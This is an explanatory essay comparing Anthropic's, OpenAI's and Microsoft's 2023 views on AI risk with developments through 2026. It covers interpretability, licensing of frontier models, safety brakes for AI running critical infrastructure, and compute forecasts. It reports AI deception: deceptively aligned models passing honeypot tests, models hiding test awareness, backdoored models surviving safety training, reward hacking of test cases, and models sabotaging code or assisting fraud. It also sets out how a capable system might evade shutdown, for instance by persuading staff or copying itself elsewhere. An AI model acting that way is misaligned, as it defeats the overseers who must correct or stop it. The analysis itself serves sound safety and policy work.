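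Anthropic's researchers have continued to disagree about how hard the safety problem is. Chris Olah, a co-founder, drew a graph that compares possible levels of difficulty to building a steam engine, the Apollo program and solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, used the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that the problem could very well be as hard as Apollo, and that there was little evidence to rule this out. Two months later, Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been, because fairly simple training had made Anthropic's models much better behaved during 2025.

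Despite their disagreement, Leike and Hubinger both wrote that people could still read and understand what the models were doing, so the good results came from the easy version of the problem. Leike called this alignment "on easy mode". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

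### Why the worst case can look like the best

Anthropic expected that, if its research went well, its models would pass even very hard tests. These would include "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems able to get away with it. A model with good aims would pass, but so would a "deceptively aligned" model, Anthropic's term for one with bad aims that recognizes the test and plays along. Perfect results could therefore indicate either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic.

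Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is secretly misaligned. If a test would catch half of all such models and this one passes, the chance falls to about 5%. But if a misaligned model would always recognize the test and pass it, the chance stays at 10% however many times the researchers repeat the test. They would then need a different kind of evidence, which Anthropic hoped to get by examining the model's internals.

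Researchers have since found that models can notice they are being tested without mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, into an English description, and the other tries to recover the activations from that description. A more accurate recovery means the description must contain more information about the activations. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

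Researchers still disagree about how far to trust these descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that follow-up experiments show some internal state that tracks the difference between a test and real use, but doubts that the tool explains that state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors commonly use the tool before releases, and adds a form of training to reduce unsupported claims in the descriptions. An auditor can use such a tool to find things worth investigating, but a clean result does not prove safety.

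Noticing a test does not show that a model has bad aims. Leike said Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The model then noticed tests less and behaved better. If awareness had been hiding bad behavior, one would expect the model to behave worse. His best guess was that awareness explained only a small part of the improvement in 2025. Still, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

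### The argument for working on frontier models

Anthropic's case for building powerful models itself starts from the view that researchers seldom make fast progress without testing their ideas on the thing they study, including in AI safety. For example, theorists had long assumed that neural networks would get stuck in poor solutions during training, but they mostly didn't. Almost nobody had predicted "adversarial examples", inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. People who only theorized about future AI might likewise prepare for the wrong problems.

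Anthropic's next premise was that small models are poor substitutes for large ones. It thought many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, including Constitutional AI, worked only on large models, and researchers had to see how each method changed as models grew. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

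This premise is plausible but not true of all safety research. Anthropic itself planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too small to be dangerous, and its early successes in understanding language models came from studying small ones.

Anthropic then claimed that safety researchers must have a frontier model of their own. Another company's customers can send its model questions, but researchers need the model itself to study its internal workings or retrain it freely. This was an obstacle in 2023, since no independent group had the weights of GPT-4. But a developer could have given safety researchers full access, a possibility Anthropic did not discuss.

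Finally, Anthropic thought someone had to put new safety methods into real products quickly, which takes an organization with experience building such products. It concluded from these arguments that the world needed an institution that could work with large models and also put safety first.

Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It gave Claude as an example of how it had handled these risks. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

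The conclusion also depends on such a company helping safety more than it harms it by adding to the race. Anthropic called this a "balancing act" but didn't try to show that the benefit would be greater than the harm. In his online working notes, Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive, partly because it never discusses incentives. He thought that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that Anthropic needed to explain at length why they would resist it.

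### What Anthropic meant to research

Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. Anthropic needed it to have strong models to study, but generally didn't publish it, to avoid speeding up everyone else. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI. "Alignment science" studies whether those methods really work and will keep working in stronger systems. Anthropic compared the last two to a blue team that builds defenses and a red team that attacks them.

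Safety and capabilities are hard to separate, because a model that follows instructions well is also easier to sell. Researchers had argued about whether RLHF was safety research at all. Anthropic thought it was, since later safety methods depended on it. Because of this overlap, a company can't show how much it cares about safety just by counting its alignment researchers. Its work on alignment science is a better indication. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would also need alignment science most, to persuade the rest of the world to stop.

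Six directions of safety research followed from this. Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability its "big, risky bet". It aimed to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a neural network, as an engineer might do with an unknown computer program, and eventually to inspect a whole model for unsafe parts. Anthropic thought this was the best chance of telling a deceptively aligned model from a good one.

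No one has yet achieved that full inspection. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term effort to understand models completely toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. However, the need for inspection has grown. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Partial methods have helped. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) described a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that can show what Claude is thinking about even when it never writes the word.

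Scalable oversight was meant to help people supervise very capable AI systems. People may be unable to judge such a system's work, the system may fool them, or there may be too much to check. Anthropic's approach was to have AI systems help with the supervision, so that a small amount of good human judgment would be enough. Leike reported that Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on this and made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer.

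There has been more success where researchers can measure the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. The agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic presents the same study in *automated alignment researchers* and notes that people had mostly discussed scalable oversight in theory until then.

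With process-oriented learning, developers would reward a model for using good methods that people can follow, not for the result alone. This was meant to keep the model from succeeding by means nobody understood, or from learning to deceive people and acquire resources because that helped it reach its goal. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level.

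Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, which often rewards results. Leike wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases", meaning that it made software tests pass without doing the work properly. Process-oriented learning was supposed to discourage this sort of shortcut. Hubinger worried most about rewarding results on long tasks in the real world. For example, a model trained to run a business for profit would have reasons to gather money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25%. It still concerned him most in November 2025, although developers had not yet done much training of that kind.

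Researchers who study generalization try to explain why a model behaves as it does in situations its developers never trained it for. If a model talks like a scheming robot, it may be repeating a story from its training data, or scheming may have become part of how it behaves everywhere. Anthropic wanted to find out which by tracing such behavior back to the data. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists an August 2023 paper describing a method for doing this and a 2026 paper proposing that Claude is something like a character in a story written by an AI. According to Hubinger, researchers still lacked the ability to predict how a model will generalize.

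Anthropic planned to create dangerous failure modes on purpose in small models, so that it could learn to recognize deception before it appeared by itself. This has been one of its more productive research directions. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained models to be secretly malicious and that ordinary safety training failed to remove the deception. By March 2026 they had built 56 models with hidden behaviors for auditors to practice on. The results on ordinary models are mixed. Leike wrote that "agentic misalignment", in which a model working on its own acts against the people it works for, had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests from September 2025. But in July 2026 the company published four case studies in which models from several developers did things such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

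Anthropic meant its work on societal impacts to reveal bias, harmful uses and economic effects, and to give policymakers information they could act on. It is the only one of the six directions aimed mainly at the second danger, social disruption. Anthropic's *Research* page now lists separate teams for societal impacts and economics.

### Commitments without a regulator

Anthropic wanted public support for safety research, but it proposed no law, agency or treaty. Matuschak asked how the company would relate to governments. This omission matters most in the pessimistic scenario, because Anthropic could stop its own work but not its competitors'. It relied on "the world's institutions" to stop them, without saying which ones or what powers they would need. OpenAI did sketch an agency two months later.

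Anthropic planned to make "externally legible commitments" "in the near future", meaning commitments that outsiders could understand and check. It would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. This went further than Altman's promise to reconsider how OpenAI released its models, because it also covered building them. Core Views doesn't specify the capability level or the safety standards. Anthropic published its first version of both in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023.

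## Microsoft: safety brakes for infrastructure and licences for powerful models

Anthropic proposed no legislation in Core Views, whereas Microsoft devoted more than a third of the Blueprint to ideas for new laws and rules. In the foreword, Brad Smith recalled that technologists and commentators had "gushed" during the Arab Spring about how social media would spread democracy, and learned five years later that people could also use it as a weapon against democracy. He wanted to think about the problems of AI sooner. He wrote that AI must always remain under human control, and that the people who build and run it can't be accountable unless the law applies to what they do.

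### The five proposals

Microsoft's first proposal was to build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished four months earlier. Microsoft promised to apply the framework to all its AI services, and to have experts from outside the product team try to make each high-risk system fail before its release, a practice called red teaming. It also suggested an executive order requiring companies that sell the US government AI for important decisions, such as who gets a public service, to declare that they followed the framework. The companies would make this declaration themselves, so a careless supplier could get through unless somebody checked.

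The second proposal was for safety brakes and the third was for a system of regulation that included licences. These two concern severe risk.

The fourth was about openness and research. Microsoft promised to report each year on how it manages AI, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) is one of those reports. It supported a public national register of high-risk AI systems. It also supported a proposed pool of computing power for academics, which it wanted to open to universities in allied countries.

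Finally, Microsoft wanted governments, companies and nonprofits to work together, using AI, on the problems that new technology causes. One of its examples was the defense of Ukraine against Russian cyberattacks. Another was the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies agreed to act against livestreams of terrorist attacks. They signed it in 2019, two months after an attacker killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand.

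Microsoft soon published versions of the plan for Europe and India. *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* linked the safety brakes to duties that the European Union was already planning for developers of high-risk AI. The version for India kept the same five points.

The second part of the Blueprint describes how Microsoft supervised its own AI. Almost 350 people worked on this, and engineers had an internal standard for identifying, measuring and reducing possible harms. Since 2019 specialists had reviewed about 600 sensitive or novel uses of AI, almost 150 of them in the previous 11 months. Smith and Kevin Scott chaired a council that oversaw the work, and a committee of the board oversaw the whole program. Such a system suits a company that sells many products, any of which might discriminate against someone or leak private data. But Smith did not think society should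 leave the guardrails to technology companies alone.

### Safety brakes

Microsoft used the history of elevators to explain the safety brakes it wanted for AI. In the 1850s the public thought elevators were too dangerous to ride in. Elisha Otis changed this at the New York World's Fair in 1854, when he cut the cable holding his elevator above the crowd and a safety brake caught it. With circuit breakers and the emergency brakes on school buses, people likewise added a way to stop a risky invention instead of banning it.

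Microsoft proposed four steps. The government would begin by defining which AI systems needed brakes. US officials recognize 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy, communications and emergency services, but much of the AI in those sectors is harmless. Nobody needs a safety brake on a customer service chatbot. Microsoft suggested starting with systems that:

- take decisions or actions affecting large networked systems;
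- process or direct physical inputs and outputs;
- operate with at least some autonomy; and
- pose a significant potential risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

Microsoft's definition requires a system to meet all four criteria. An AI system that trades shares could do enormous economic harm, but it would probably fall outside the definition because it doesn't direct anything physical. An AI agent that broke into a power company's computers from outside might meet all four, but lawmakers couldn't rely on the attacker to build in a brake. The proposal works for AI that someone has deliberately put in charge of infrastructure.

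Second, the law would require developers to build in the brakes from the start. A system would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences and be able to switch off.

The third step was for operators to test and monitor each system in the setting where they used it. Microsoft wrote that it "should be provable" that people could remain in control at all times. That is a very demanding standard for anything that contains a large neural network. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that nobody can trace a model's behavior to particular training data or settings of its weights. But an operator could still prove something about the equipment around the model, for example that a switch disconnects it.

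Under the fourth step, these systems would run only in licensed data centers. The operator would have its own means of intervening if the brake in the application failed. Microsoft called this "a second and separate layer of protection".

An electricity grid is harder to make safe with a brake than an elevator, whose car can't fall once the brake has stopped it. Supply has to match demand from one second to the next, so simply switching off the AI that controls a grid could cause the blackout the brake was meant to prevent. Something else, such as conventional software or trained staff, has to take over, and the operator has to keep it ready. Microsoft noted that pilots, not machines, make the decisions in dangerous moments on a plane, and that school bus drivers learn to use the emergency brake. It did not explain what should take over from an AI system that the brake had stopped.

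Otis's brake also needed no judgment, because the broken cable set it off. A brake for AI has to recognize "unintended behavior", which is easy if the AI tries to disconnect half a city but much harder if each of its orders looks reasonable and the damage appears hours later.

### Different rules for applications, models and data centers

Microsoft thought the law should follow the layers in which companies build AI. The bottom layer is a data center full of specialized chips. Developers use it to train a model such as GPT-4, and other companies build applications on the model. Different people run each layer and can prevent different problems, so Microsoft proposed separate duties for each.

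| Layer | Who is responsible | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Organizations that use AI in a product or service | Compliance with existing law, plus safety brakes where AI controls critical infrastructure |
| Models | Developers of highly capable models | Notice of large training runs, risk assessment, testing before release, licensed deployment and monitoring afterwards |
| Data centers | Companies that run the computers for those models | A licence based on security, customer checks, reports of large training runs, and the means to apply safety brakes |

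For most applications, Microsoft wanted governments to enforce existing laws. A bank may not discriminate by race or sex when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to make the decision. But Microsoft thought regulators would need more expertise. The Food and Drug Administration would have to judge clinical trials that used AI, and the Federal Aviation Administration would have to judge aircraft designed with AI.

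Microsoft thought the most capable models needed new laws, partly because nobody could fully predict what they would be able to do. Larger models had shown abilities that Microsoft and others had not foreseen and could not observe in smaller ones. Microsoft believed that American developers had so far held themselves to high standards, but that society should not depend on their self-restraint. Other developers might underestimate the dangers or want to use AI as a weapon. Microsoft therefore endorsed the licences that Altman had proposed to the Senate the week before, and a new regulator to issue them.

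Under Microsoft's licensing proposal, a developer would tell the regulator before starting a large training run. The developer would then look for dangerous or unexpected abilities, have its own staff and outside experts test the model, and pass several checkpoints. Riskier models would face tighter limits on deployment, and monitoring would continue after release. Microsoft said little about when the regulator should refuse a licence.

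Microsoft also wanted the licensing system to give countries with shared safety goals a basis for cooperation, and mentioned efforts at the G7 and between the United States and the European Union. It pointed out that moving a model's weights across borders was "currently trivial", so one country's rules could not contain a model for long. Microsoft's proposal was more modest than the one OpenAI had made three days earlier, because it did not call for an international body with the power to inspect. It also offered weaker protection against a country that did not share those safety goals.

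### Why compute was only a stopgap

Microsoft wanted to require licences only for frontier models, so someone would have to decide which models qualify. A regulator could set a threshold of training compute, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that had been exactly at the threshold with an eighth of the compute, and would not need a licence. A new kind of model could make the threshold obsolete even sooner.

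Microsoft preferred to define the abilities that mattered for safety and security, and to require a licence for models that had them. It also wanted licensing to cover breakthroughs that people needed to understand before going further. It admitted that this approach would be more complicated and that the research was not ready. It therefore said governments might begin with a compute threshold, but should replace it with one based on capability "in short order".

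Even if that research succeeds and the regulator uses capability to decide who can release a model, it would probably still need a compute threshold for training runs. Microsoft wanted developers to notify the regulator before a large run, when there would be no model to test.

### Know your cloud, customer and content

Microsoft borrowed much of its plan for data centers from banking. To prevent money laundering, banks must check who their customers are, judge how risky each one is and watch for suspicious transactions. This rule is usually called "know your customer", and Microsoft extended it to three duties.

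Under "know your cloud", the developer of a powerful model would have to use a licensed data center. To get a licence, the data center's operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly show that it complied with export controls. The operator would also exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator.

"Know your customer" is closest to the banking rule. For sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with a customer would have to know who was getting access to the model. That company might be the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator, and Microsoft had not worked out who should collect and keep the information. Data centers might also report any use of compute that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator would find out if someone was training a powerful model without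 telling it.

Microsoft was not quite consistent about which data centers needed a licence. At one point it mentioned those that developers used for "testing or deployment", but its chart of the scheme also includes training. The chart makes more sense, since otherwise a data center used only for training would not need a licence, even though training was the work the regulator most wanted to know about.

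The third duty, "know your content", would require labels on AI-generated material such as video and audio, so that people could tell what a machine had made. Labels could help against fraud and political deception, but they have little to do with keeping control of a powerful AI system.

### An AI system that balances an electricity grid

Suppose the operator of a regional grid wants to use AI to balance supply and demand. The system would forecast demand, adjust the output of power plants and batteries, and disconnect some customers in an emergency. A software company builds the system on a frontier model from an AI developer, which runs the model in another company's data center.

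Microsoft's proposed rules would start to apply before a model was trained. The developer would choose a licensed data center and notify the regulator of the training run. The data center would separately report the heavy use of compute, and the regulator could compare the two reports.

Once the model was trained, the developer and outside experts would look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a grid. The regulator would then license the model for certain uses. If those uses did not include running infrastructure, the software company would have to find another model.

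The finished grid system meets all four of Microsoft's criteria, so the software company must build in a brake. It might have conventional software take over and call the staff if the AI tries to disconnect more than 2% of customers at once, or if the grid's frequency leaves its normal range. The grid operator would test the AI and the brake with its own equipment, because a model can do well in general tests and still fail on a particular grid. The ordinary laws on electricity supply would also apply, and the operator could not escape them by blaming the AI.

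While the system was running, the companies would check who had access to it. If the brake failed, staff at the data center could cut off the model themselves. This would help only if they heard about the problem in time and the grid could run without the model. Microsoft expected the operator, the data center and the regulators to coordinate closely and regularly.

These arrangements have a good chance of catching an accidental error by the AI. They could also help if someone stole a password and used the system to cause a blackout. It would be much harder for them to stop an AI system that was trying to avoid being stopped.

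### Could a capable system work around its brakes?

Microsoft itself raised the objection that AI systems, if they became more capable than people, might be able to override the brakes, or predict people's response at every step and plan around it.

Microsoft wrote that the models of 2023 could not evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. The Alignment Research Center, an independent organization, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for this and other dangerous abilities and concluded that neither model was capable enough. Microsoft added that such research had to continue and that the whole industry should commit to these tests. It also said governments needed to act on frontier models to "get ahead of the future", and it proposed licences for them.

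The test results don't answer the objection, because it was about systems more capable than people and GPT-4 was not one. Results from 2023 are also very weak evidence about the models of 2026. In September 2026, *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reported on models that could break into computer systems, citing the recent attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face as an example.

Licensing is a better answer, but it works only if tests can identify, before release, which models are strong enough to defeat the brakes. The regulator could then keep those models away from the grid, while brakes protected people from the weaker ones. Microsoft named no test result that would disqualify a model, and it conceded elsewhere in the Blueprint that, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only after a controlled release to users. Anthropic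 had warned two months earlier that a deceptive model might recognize a test and pass it.

The separate control in the data center may add more protection than Microsoft's reply suggests. An AI system may know that a switch exists but be unable to reach it. It could still avoid giving anyone a reason to use the switch, talk the staff out of using it, or copy itself elsewhere first, but each of these is harder than disabling a brake inside software it already controls.

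Microsoft has since taken the possibility more seriously. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the dangerous abilities that the company checks its most advanced models for. A model with this ability could undermine human control, for example through deception, until nobody could reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

Nadella's central argument in October 2026 was that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so the controls on a model must be outside the model. He traced this to a 1970s principle of information security, that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He wanted companies to treat AI models as they treat powerful employees, who may be honest but can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. Companies give such employees an identity, limit their access and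 keep records of what they do.

Nadella also warned against relying on one model to watch another. If a company can't see inside a model, the software that directs it or the model that checks it, the company has only "nested black boxes". He wanted records of every meaningful action that people could read and nobody could alter, and audits that did not depend on the model under review. Constantin (2026) highlighted the proposal closest to the Blueprint in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*: an "emergency brake" that would let authorised staff stop a model at any point in its work. Nadella was still making the case in November, when he told an audience at an Australian bank to surround models "with very capable layers", as Neely (2026) reported in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*.

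Nadella wanted containment wherever a company gave a model sensitive data or important work, whereas the Blueprint asked for brakes only on certain systems in critical infrastructure. But the Blueprint asked for laws, and he asked for good engineering and industry standards. He set aside what he called "the hard problem of alignment", and accepted that more advanced models would need more advanced containment. His essay deals well with models that make mistakes or that attackers have compromised, but it doesn't explain how to contain a system much cleverer than the people who designed the containment.

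Microsoft has also sought to make models that would not try to bypass a brake. In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Reuters reported in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) that the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand. Any violation would count as a failure, even if the model completed the task. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027.

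The Code and Nadella's controls partly back each other up. If training produces a model that accepts shutdown, the brake is needed less, and it is still available if training fails. But putting a rule in a document doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow it.

### What Microsoft was afraid of

Microsoft did not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence in the Blueprint's foreword or legal proposals. It attributed doubts about controlling AI to "thoughtful individuals" and moved quickly to electricity, water and traffic systems. Its chief technology officer signed the statement on extinction five days after the Blueprint was published.

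Writing for legislators in this way makes sense because they can vote for brakes on AI that runs a water system without having to decide whether AI might end humanity. Officials can also inspect a water system and already know how to regulate one. But people who take existential risk seriously worry most about systems that gain power nobody meant to give them. Microsoft's safety brakes cover only systems that somebody has put in charge, so only the licences would cover the others.

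By 2026 Microsoft was writing about superintelligence directly. Its draft AI Code of Conduct, quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), calls controlling such systems "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". In the draft, Microsoft expects them to surpass people at most tasks within the next decade. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a similar point two days after its release. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he added that control "may well be impossible" if a system believed it might be conscious and have rights, and he criticized Anthropic for training Claude to treat the question as open.

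Suleyman still did not find estimates of extinction risk useful. When Herrera asked about the view of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI had more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, Suleyman called it "not really a helpful frame". He wanted AI companies to coordinate by disclosing their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, but said the companies had yet to find a neutral third party, agree on what its evaluators would do inside a company, set a date, or settle the details with regulators.

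### The interests of a cloud operator

Microsoft rents out data centers, and in the Blueprint it asked for a law requiring the most powerful AI to run in licensed data centers. A large company with its own security staff and lawyers could get such a licence more easily than a small one. Microsoft anticipated the suspicion that the proposal would favour its own business, and wrote that a licensed operator need not be "a hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft", one of the few companies with data centers on an enormous scale. A power company or an AI developer could build its own facility and apply for a licence. Microsoft also expected developers to have several licensed suppliers to choose from.

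The disclaimer doesn't address whether everyone who may apply can afford to. A small water company that could not pay for its own secure data center would have to rent space in someone else's, quite possibly Microsoft's. The rules for AI applications were also convenient for Microsoft, since many of the duties under existing law would fall on its customers. However, Microsoft acknowledged that developers and customers often share responsibility, and offered to help customers comply.

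Still, Microsoft could have asked for less if it had only wanted to keep out competitors. Its plan would have required the company to open its data centers to a regulator, check its customers and report some of their work. It could have lost the right to run the most valuable models if it failed to do so.

Nadella's 2026 argument also suits Microsoft's business. If customers should trust the model as little as possible, they need more software around it, and Microsoft was already selling GPT-4 with its own safety systems on top in 2023. This commercial interest is a reason to check whether the controls work. Companies can do that themselves, because Nadella wants them to test the whole system continuously, including how it responds to failures and attacks.

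## How dangerous the companies said AI would be, and what has happened since

All three companies warned that people might lose control of AI, but they had different accidents in mind. Anthropic and, in the February post, Altman worried about a system that was more competent than its makers and pursued its own goals. Microsoft worried about losing control of the software that runs a power grid. In the May post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever didn't explain how superintelligence would cause harm.

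They also differed about what people might do with AI. Altman and Microsoft gave misuse more attention than Anthropic did, and only Altman warned of an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. Anthropic wrote more vaguely about shifts in power within and between nations, and Microsoft wrote little about who might gain power from AI.

| Text | How soon | How likely | The models of 2023 |
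|---|---|---|---|
| February post | AGI soon or far in the future | No figure; OpenAI will act as if the risks are existential | More caution needed as models approach AGI |
| Core Views | Perhaps within a decade | More than 10% for human-level AI by 2033; no figure for catastrophe | Not an imminent concern |
| May post | Conceivably within ten years | A "possibility" of existential risk | Risks like those of other internet technologies |
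| The Blueprint | No date | No figure | Unable to evade oversight, but the most capable need new laws |

None of the companies gave a probability of catastrophe, so nobody can judge how accurately they forecast one. Their claims about the speed of progress and the abilities of AI systems are easier to check.

### Whether GPT-4 was dangerous enough to regulate

OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about the models people were already using, although they were partners and published three days apart. OpenAI wrote that the risks of "today's systems" felt "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and it wanted no licences or audits for models below a significant threshold. Microsoft wanted a licensing law for "highly capable" models and gave GPT-4 as its example.

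Microsoft added that it wanted to regulate only the few models at the frontier, not "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". But GPT-4 was one of those few, so a model like it would have needed a licence under Microsoft's plan, while OpenAI's plan would have exempted it.

The companies had different reasons for wanting models regulated. OpenAI was concerned about systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", and GPT-4 wasn't one. Microsoft was concerned about unexpected abilities, because large models had shown some that it couldn't see in smaller ones. If developers can't tell in advance which model will be dangerous, a rule that covers only dangerous models may take effect too late. Microsoft had the better argument on this point, though nothing GPT-4 did contradicted OpenAI's comparison with the internet.

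### Computing power

Anthropic expected the compute used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold between March 2023 and March 2028, or roughly fourfold a year. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Anthropic's forecast is at the low end of that range.

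A trend line can hide a recent slowdown, so the table also compares individual later models with the best models of 2023. Anthropic thought those 2023 models had used about 12,500 times as much compute as GPT-2. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts GPT-2's training run at about 10²¹ operations, which makes the 2023 figure around 1.25 × 10²⁵.

| Date | Growth since March 2023 if Anthropic's forecast is on schedule | Estimated growth |
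|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 times | 40 times (xAI's Grok 4) |
| April 2026 | 70 times | 80 times (Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview; speculative) |
| December 2026 | 180 times | Unknown |
| March 2028 | 1,000 times | |

The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which listed it in September 2026 as the largest known training run. The figure for Mythos is much less certain. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, guesses it from Anthropic's overall supply of compute and reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models.

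Growth in compute hasn't been steady. OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had for the previous model. According to Transformer, this was because OpenAI didn't have enough chips to train a much larger model while also serving its customers, and because researchers had found a cheaper way to improve models by putting more compute into post-training. This produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer.

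On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best models gained 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. Anthropic's forecast of the growth in compute was about right, but it didn't account for better methods, which also contributed to the gains.

The last stretch to March 2028 may be the hardest. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips and occupy about half of OpenAI's supply for three months. Anthropic's thousandfold run would be more than twelve times larger, so it would need at least 2.5 million such chips for the same length of time. The largest known data center has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects to have one with the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

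Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. If developers stop lengthening their runs, compute could grow more slowly after 2027 unless they add chips faster. Anthropic's forecast might come true a year late, but that would make little difference to the company's argument.

### Ten years to expert-level AI

In its May 2023 post, OpenAI forecast that AI could exceed experts in most domains and do the work of a large corporation by May 2033. Less than halfway through that period, AI systems have outperformed the smartest people in some intellectual competitions and have outperformed human researchers in Wen and colleagues' study of scalable oversight.

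The forecast therefore looks too cautious in subjects where answers can be checked. But OpenAI's phrase "most domains" also covers expert work without checkable answers, where the forecast is harder to judge. A good lawyer, for example, has to know which risks a client can accept, and no benchmark has an answer key for that.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that feedback loops from using AI in AI research "could make this transition especially swift". It saw the beginnings of these loops in models that wrote code for its researchers.

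METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since measured this at Anthropic. It had staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

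METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It measured this mainly with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's tentative guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If so, without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of double. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

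These numbers are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Epoch AI describes the industry's best scores as rising in a straight line since September 2024, which on its own shows no recent acceleration. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, or its older scores may have been too low.

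Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

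Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the findings as a sign that little time was left. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. He wrote that "a naive extrapolation" put RSI less than a year away.

But we can't get that date by comparing two periods. If AI doubled the speed of research and the speed then stayed there, progress would be fast but wouldn't keep accelerating. For that to happen, each gain would have to increase the speed again, even as problems got harder and experiments still needed chips and time. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously but not a measurement of future acceleration.

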